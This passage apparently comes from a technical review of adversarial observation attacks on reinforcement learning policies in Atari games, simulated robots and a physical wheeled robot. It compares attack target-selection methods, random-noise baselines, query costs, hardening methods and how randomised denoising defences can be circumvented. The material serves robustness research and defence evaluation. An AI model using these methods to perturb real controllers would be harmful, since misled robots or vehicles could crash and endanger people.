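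A likely reason is the size of the attacker's action. The attacker chooses 17 numbers at each step on HalfCheetah but 28,224 on Atari. The bounds against the DQN victims were between 0.0002 and 0.001, less than a single brightness step in an 8-bit image, and nearly all random choices within them leave the victim's action unchanged. The attacker's reward then doesn't depend on what it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Huang, Jin and colleagues' *SEBA* did learn to attack robot controllers through camera images, but with a bound of about 0.03 and victims whose continuous actions respond to small changes.

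An attacker can also simplify the learning problem before training. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) was an early attempt to find attacks that are optimal for a stated objective instead of borrowing heuristics from image classification. According to *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Russo and Proutiere's method extracts a short list of features from each image and trains the attacker on those, but choosing the features requires expert knowledge of the task.

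### When a changed action does little harm

The robot results show that changing the action as much as possible can lower the return far less than the worst attack does. Changing the action lowers the return only if the original action was better and the agent can't make up the loss later.

A robot is at the start of a narrow bridge. Going straight gives a return of 10, and waiting for a moment gives 9 because the robot crosses slightly later. Turning left gives −40 because the robot falls off. The policy samples its action, and the attacker has found two perturbations within the bound. The change in the table is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probability.

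| Observation | Straight | Wait | Left | Change in probabilities | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – | 8.92 |
| Perturbation A | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 8.61 |
| Perturbation B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.05 |

Perturbation A changes the action probabilities more than four times as much as B, but the robot loses only 0.31 points under A and about 9 under B. An attacker who maximises the change in probabilities would pick A, as would one who uses Qu and colleagues' margin, which is positive for A and negative for B. If the robot always took its most likely action, B would have no effect and A would lower its score by one point.

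An attacker who can read action values would see that turning left is the worst option and push the victim toward it, as Pan and colleagues do. But action values assume that the victim plays normally from the next step on, which is not the case if the attack continues.

Suppose a delivery van reaches a fork. The mountain road normally gives a return of 10 and the valley road gives 6, so the van takes the mountain road. An attacker can later cause a crash on the mountain road, which reduces the return to 0, but can only force a detour in the valley, which reduces it to 5. If the attacker changes the van's action at the fork, or pushes it towards the action with the lower value, the van goes to the valley and the attacker can only reduce the return to 5. The attacker does better by leaving the van alone at the fork and attacking on the mountain, which reduces the return to 0.

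*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* uses small examples like the fork to prove that four common proxies can miss the worst attack: lowering the probability of the best action, raising the probability of the worst, minimising the expected action value, and maximising the change in the action distribution. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example on a grid. The routes to the best and worst cells leave one square in the same direction, so an attack that always changes the victim's action there keeps the victim away from the worst cell.

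Theory does link action changes to return, but only in one direction. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves that an attack can't lower the victim's value by more than α times the largest total variation distance it can cause, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

So a policy whose action probabilities barely change is safe, but the result doesn't imply that a large change is harmful. The limit is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the discounted return can't exceed 100. Once the probabilities can change by more than about 0.5%, the limit is larger than any possible loss of return.

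### Using reward to choose the target

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* measures the gap on Atari with a two-part attack. A "director" network learns by reinforcement learning which action the victim should take at each step, and an "actor" perturbs the observation to push the victim towards that action, taking one step along the victim's exact gradient. The director chooses from a short list of actions instead of 28,224 pixel values, so it can learn even though the pixel-level attacker failed. The table compares this attack with three proxies on DQN victims.

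| Game | ε | No attack | Less likely best action | Lowest action value | Largest probability change | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 2,304 |
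| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 869 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 | 130 | 0 |

On RoadRunner, maximising the change in probabilities left the victim with 78% of its points, while the director left it with none at the same bound. The ranking of the proxies changes from game to game, so an attacker can't know in advance which one to use. The action-value and probability-change attacks took ten gradient steps per frame and the actor took one, so the director's advantage probably comes from better targets rather than a better search for the perturbation. The director needed 5 million frames of training to learn those targets.

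Qiaoben and colleagues choose targets more efficiently. They train a separate "deceptive" policy on the negated reward to do as badly as possible in the environment. They then perturb the victim's observations so that its action probabilities resemble the deceptive policy's. Training the deceptive policy took 1 million steps on Atari and 1,000 on the simulated robots, and did not involve the victim.

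Against DQN victims, with ten gradient steps per frame, the deceptive policy reduced the Qbert score from 9,402 to 14, compared with 210 for an attack that lowered the probability of the preferred action. On Space Invaders, the two attacks reduced the score to 0 and 172 respectively. The deceptive policy also produced the lowest scores against PPO victims on four Atari games, though its lead varied. With each attack at its strongest, it reduced the Qbert score to 127, compared with 331 for an attack that maximised the change in probabilities, but the Space Invaders scores were 166 and 172. Its lead was much larger against PPO policies controlling simulated robots. On Walker2d, it reduced the reward to −30, compared with 902 for the probability-change attack.

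A deceptive policy is a good target only if the bound allows the attacker to make the victim follow it. In the bridge example, if the attacker can push the victim towards waiting but not towards turning left, the victim loses almost nothing. The director avoids this problem because it trains with the real victim, so its training reflects what each target achieves.

Both methods compute their perturbations from the victim's exact gradients, but an attacker with score feedback could substitute the query-based searches described earlier. With the deceptive policy, the attack would still take up to 400 queries per frame, because the policy itself adds none. A director would need far more queries because it needs a perturbation at every training step. At 400 queries per step, 5 million steps would take 2 billion queries, or about nine days for a DQN that processes one query at a time in 0.4 milliseconds.

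## Do these attacks do more harm than random noise, and do they work on hardened policies?

The simplest check on any of these attacks is to compare it with random noise of the same size. If the noise lowers the return as much as the computed perturbation does, the policy is fragile, but the attacker's search added nothing. Two early studies of image-based policies got opposite results from this comparison.

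### Two findings about noise

Zhao and colleagues trained a network to imitate the victim from 500 recorded episodes and used its gradients to compute perturbations. They compared these with Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squared changes) on Pong, Space Invaders and Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with four sensor readings. Over 20 runs per setting, noise lowered the reward about as much as the computed perturbations did. On Pong, a length of 0.8 was enough to make the agent fail, while on Space Invaders this took at least 4.0. These lengths equal changes of about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel when spread evenly over an 84 by 84 image.

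Pan and colleagues found that random noise did no harm on the driving simulator TORCS. In the 2019 version of their paper, they added one pattern of uniform random noise to every frame after the first 10 or 60. The reward was between 582 and 604, compared with 571 without an attack. Patterns computed from finite differences on those first frames cut the reward to between 8 and 27.

The two results are compatible because the perturbations came from different sources. Zhao and colleagues tested perturbations transferred from an imitation of the victim, which can be little better than noise if the imitation's gradients differ from the victim's. In the idealised case where all 7,056 slopes have the same size m, random signs typically change the loss by 84εm, and a signed step with only 50.6% of its signs right does no better.

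On Cartpole, perturbations computed from the imitation's gradients changed the victim's action more often than noise did, so the gradients contained some information. The extra changes didn't lower the reward further, probably because the attack pushed the victim towards any different action, harmful or not. Zhao and colleagues also found that their attacks weakened after the start of an episode. They suspect that the imitation, trained on normal play, predicted badly in the unfamiliar states that followed. An attacker who queries the victim avoids this problem by reading its real output in every state.

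Zhao and colleagues also argue that earlier attacks, including white-box ones, do barely more harm than noise. Their reward experiments are weaker evidence for this, because they use only perturbations transferred from the imitation. An attack that uses exact gradients can do much more harm than noise, as it did on the simulated robot Hopper, though on Walker2d the same attack did no more harm than noise.

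Pan and colleagues' main results include random noise only for TORCS, so noise alone may explain some of the damage they report on Pong. Their finite-difference attack cut the Pong agent's reward from 6 to −13 while changing each pixel by at most 0.01. On one Pong image, that bound allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 0.84, about the size at which random noise was enough to defeat Zhao and colleagues' agent. The reward fell just as far at half the bound, which is harder to explain by noise, but the two groups trained different agents, so the noise level that defeated one may not apply to the other.

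### What a fair comparison with noise needs

A fixed noise pattern is a reasonable control for an attack that reuses one pattern, but a poor one for an attack that computes a new perturbation for every frame. A policy that reads stacked images can detect motion by comparing them. A fixed pattern is identical in each image, so it largely cancels out, while noise that changes every frame could look like movement. A single pattern may also be unusually harmless, so the experimenter should try several.

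The noise also has to match the attack in size. Uniform noise within a bound of ε changes each pixel by ε/2 on average, while a signed step changes it by the full ε. Noise that moves every pixel by +ε or −ε at random would be a closer match. Zhao and colleagues' choice of Euclidean length has the opposite problem, because it lets noise change some pixels by more than a per-pixel bound would allow. Gaussian noise of length 0.8 on a Pong image has a standard deviation of about 0.01 per pixel, but the largest of its 7,056 changes is typically near 0.04, which an attack with a bound of 0.01 on every pixel could not produce.

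Finally, the random-noise baseline should have the same query budget as the attack. If the attack makes 200 queries, the baseline should try 200 random patterns and keep the one with the lowest loss. The table gives the results for the idealised case, in units of εm.

| Perturbation | Queries | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One uniform random pattern | 0 | About 48, up or down |
| One random-sign pattern | 0 | About 84, up or down |
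| Best of 200 random-sign patterns | 200 | 230 |
| Best of 14,112 random-sign patterns | 14,112 | 330 |
| Signed step from 100 random directions | 200 | 670 |
| Signed step from full finite differences | 14,112 | 7,056 |

With 200 queries, estimating the gradient is about three times as effective as picking the best of 200 noise patterns, and the gap widens with more queries. If a gradient-estimating attack on a real policy does no more damage than the best noise pattern, either its estimate is poor or its one-step loss is only weakly related to the return. None of the finite-difference experiments on policies described so far includes this best-of-noise control.

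### Attacks that need no queries

A query-based attack also has to outperform attacks that don't use queries to justify making them. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the finite-difference attack clearly outperformed the substitute-policy attack only on TORCS at the smaller perturbation bound.

The 2019 version also tested an attack that uses queries to train the substitute. The attacker records the victim's action values on a set of observations, converts them to probabilities with a softmax, and trains the substitute to reproduce those probabilities. On TORCS, this attack and finite differences both did more damage than the substitutes trained without queries. Training the substitute this way takes one query per recorded observation, and the attack then takes none, so it could need far fewer queries than estimating a new gradient for every frame.

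The strongest recent attack without queries is the one in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. Its victims have learned to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. The cost counts steps on which the controller breaks a rule, such as a speed limit. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and access to a matching environment, and it trains three networks:

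- a substitute policy of its own;
- a scoring network that learns to tell the safe controller's observations from the substitute's;
- a dynamics model that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each step, the attacker feeds a perturbed observation to the substitute, predicts where the resulting action would lead, and scores that prediction. It takes 25 signed gradient steps towards observations that look least like safe behaviour, then passes the result to the real controller.

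The experiments covered five simulated tasks at three perturbation bounds each, with 50 episodes per condition. The attack raised the safety cost more than the noise baselines, which included random signs at the full bound, in 12 of the 15 conditions. In seven conditions it also beat two attacks that use the victim's own critics. On DroneRun at the largest bound, the cost rose from 0 to 256 in episodes of at most 300 steps.

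Noise sometimes did more harm than the attack, though. On DroneRun with a bound of 0.10, uniform noise raised the cost to about 129, while the attack raised it to only 66. In a separate test on more victims, the attack beat noise in 19 of 33 conditions when it used the target's own recordings, and in 25 when it used recordings from a different controller for the same task. The attack's advantage over noise is therefore real but less dependable than the main comparison suggests.

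The results were clearer on a physical robot, a small wheeled one that drove around an indoor track. Its input was 130 numbers, 128 of which summarised its camera image. With changes to each number limited to 0.1, the demonstration-guided attack sent the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot stayed on the track in all five runs with uniform noise and all 20 runs without an attack. Two simpler attacks, which only tried to change the substitute's action as much as possible, succeeded in 10 of 25 runs between them.

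One of those simpler attacks succeeded in all five runs when given the victim's exact gradients, and its average damage per run rose from 35% to 84%. An attacker with query access could closely approximate the exact gradient using central differences, which take 260 queries for 130 inputs. Exact gradients helped the demonstration-guided attack less, raising its damage from 65% to 82%, an increase that could be due to chance. Queries may therefore help an attacker most when the attacker doesn't know which actions are harmful. This is an inference from the study's white-box results, since it did not include a query-only attack.

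### Policies trained to resist perturbations

Most published attacks target policies that nobody has tried to protect. Developers can harden a policy by penalising it during training when a small change to its observation changes its action. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, did this for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset instead of acting in the environment. For each recorded state s, their training reduces

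max over ŝ within ε of s: D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where D measures the difference between two action distributions. The training therefore contains an attack of its own, a search for the perturbation ŝ that changes the policy most.

RORL applies a similar penalty to the value networks. It also draws random perturbed states and lowers the estimated values there when its ten value networks disagree. These draws are zeroth-order because they need no gradient with respect to the observation. Yang and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the computation needed to sample adversarial states. Training for 1,000 steps took 30 seconds, compared with 13 without these additions.

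The experiments used the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with perturbation bounds ε of up to 0.3 on sensor readings scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The zeroth-order attack draws 50 random perturbations at each step and keeps the one that changes the action distribution most, or the one whose resulting action has the lowest value. The mixed-order attack starts from 20 random perturbations and takes ten gradient steps of ε/10 from each. Random noise alone did little harm to any of the policies, and the mixed-order attack did more damage than the zeroth-order one. RORL resisted all the attacks better than two methods without smoothing.

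Simple arithmetic would predict the gap between the two attacks. Suppose the loss is linear in 17 sensor readings with equal slopes. The best of 50 uniform samples achieves about 30% of the largest possible fall in the loss. If each gradient step moves every reading by ε/10 in the harmful direction, the best of the gradient attack's 20 starts achieves about 90%. On one 84 by 84 image, the best of 50 samples would achieve 1.5%.

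An attacker who can query the controller could therefore do more than the zeroth-order result shows. Estimating the gradient over 17 readings takes 34 queries, so ten gradient steps from one start take 340. An attacker with a copy of the controller could make that many queries at every time step without access to its gradients. However, Yang and colleagues gave their attacks the value networks, which a deployed controller is unlikely to include.

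A second kind of hardening, adversarial training, exposes the policy to attacks while it learns. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* tested both kinds. The table gives the average safety cost under that paper's attack at a bound of 0.10.

| How the victim was trained | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against attacks that maximise cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
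| With uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty, best variant | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

On CarCircle, adversarial training cut the cost under noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the computed attack still caused a cost of 65 or more. On DroneRun, the computed attack did more harm to the adversarially trained controllers than to the unprotected one. Testing these controllers with noise alone would therefore have overestimated their protection.

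Smoothness penalties worked better, but they could reduce performance when there was no attack. One smoothed controller earned 553 on DroneRun without an attack, compared with 1,137 for the unprotected controller. RORL's smoothing, which used smaller perturbations in its benchmark runs, did not show this loss. Its average score there was 85.7, compared with 82.9 for the best rival. Even the best variant in the table wasn't fully safe on CarCircle, where an attack with its exact gradients raised the cost to 7.5, about nine times what the attack without queries achieved. Each cell of the table comes from one trained controller, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

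A wider safety margin also helped. Slower controllers for the CarRun task had no safety cost at bounds up to 0.10, even under an attack with exact gradients. Without an attack, they earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the faster controller.

### When a defence hides the gradient

A defence can defeat a gradient attack without making the policy any harder to fool. Suppose we round each input to the three-input policy to one decimal. At (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) the first action still leads by z = 0.2. A tiny change to any input now has no effect, so the exact gradient is zero and gives a white-box attacker no direction to move in.

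The signed step of 0.06 from earlier still works. The attacker submits (0.04, 0.26, 0.34), the defence rounds this to (0.0, 0.3, 0.3), and z falls to −0.15. The rounded policy is slightly easier to attack, since a step of 0.055 now flips the action when it didn't before.

Whether a query attack finds this weakness depends on its probe size. Central differences with δ = 0.01 give zero for every input, while δ = 0.06 gives slopes of about 3.3, −1.7 and 0.8. The slopes without rounding are 2, −1 and 0.5, so these estimates are too large, but their signs are right and the signed step succeeds. Uesato and colleagues' query attack defeated JPEG compression on image classifiers in the same way.

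A successful query attack proves that the weakness exists, because the attacker has found an observation within the bound that makes the policy misbehave. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the policy is robust, because the probe may have been too small, the search too short, or the loss too flat for any query to show progress. Comparing the query attack with an exact-gradient attack is more informative. If the query attack lowers the same one-step loss further than the exact-gradient attack does at the same bound, the gradients are misleading. Comparing returns instead can be misleading, since the perturbation with the lowest loss isn't always the most harmful.

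Defences that clean the input need this kind of test. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) keep the trained policy unchanged and put two networks, a detector and a denoiser, in front of it. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sequences of observations. If any input value differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold, the denoiser replaces the observation with its estimate of the true one. Xiong and colleagues train the denoiser by attacking recorded observations, so training never requires running the robot under attack.

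Xiong and colleagues report that, on simulated robots under four kinds of attack, the defence performs about as well as the best adversarial training and doesn't reduce performance when there is no attack. They also argue that its random components, which sample part of each reconstruction, form a "natural barrier" to attacks. But randomness can hide a gradient without removing the weakness. Two identical queries to the defended system may return different actions, and the output jumps at the threshold.

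An attacker with a copy could average repeated queries, restoring the networks' memory before each one. It could also search for perturbations that stay below the threshold and so reach the policy unaltered. If such a search failed despite large probes and many repeats, that would be much better evidence for the defence than a failed gradient attack.

### The quality of the evidence

Pan and colleagues' experiments remain the main direct test of finite-difference attacks on policies, but they used small networks. The image policies in the 2019 version had three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, with about 1.7 million weights in total. One of the two HalfCheetah networks had about 5,700 weights. The results may not hold for the large pretrained models that now control some robots.

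Pan and colleagues report TORCS rewards over only 500 frames and without intervals, although they give spreads for their query counts. The noise results give a rough idea of the uncertainty, since harmless noise moved the reward from 571 to as much as 604. That 33-point change is as large as the gap between finite differences and the substitute at a bound of 0.05. Rewards may vary less once the car fails early, but without repeated runs the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two methods. The drop from 571 to about 12 is far too large to be chance.

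The 2022 version treats white-box attacks as an upper bound on performance, but the white-box attack in its tables takes only one signed step using the exact gradient. In the 2019 version, a network trained with the victim's weights to generate perturbations did more damage on TORCS and caused more crashes than the single-step attack. Finite-difference attacks that match the single-step attack are therefore only as strong as a fairly weak white-box attack.

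The studies also give the attacker different access to the victim and measure their bounds in different ways, so a larger drop in one study doesn't mean its method is better.

An attack can make a policy much less safe while barely lowering its return. On the driving task MetaDrive, the demonstration-guided attack raised the average safety cost from 0.01 to 11.93, but the reward only fell from 257 to 247. Total safety cost can also understate harm, because a drone that crashes early has fewer steps in which to break a rule. On DroneCircle, attacks with larger bounds lowered the total cost for this reason, even though the drone broke the rule on a larger share of its steps.

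The recent experiments in *BadWAM* and *SEBA* are better controlled, but neither paper measures how well a query attack works on a hardened reinforcement learning policy.
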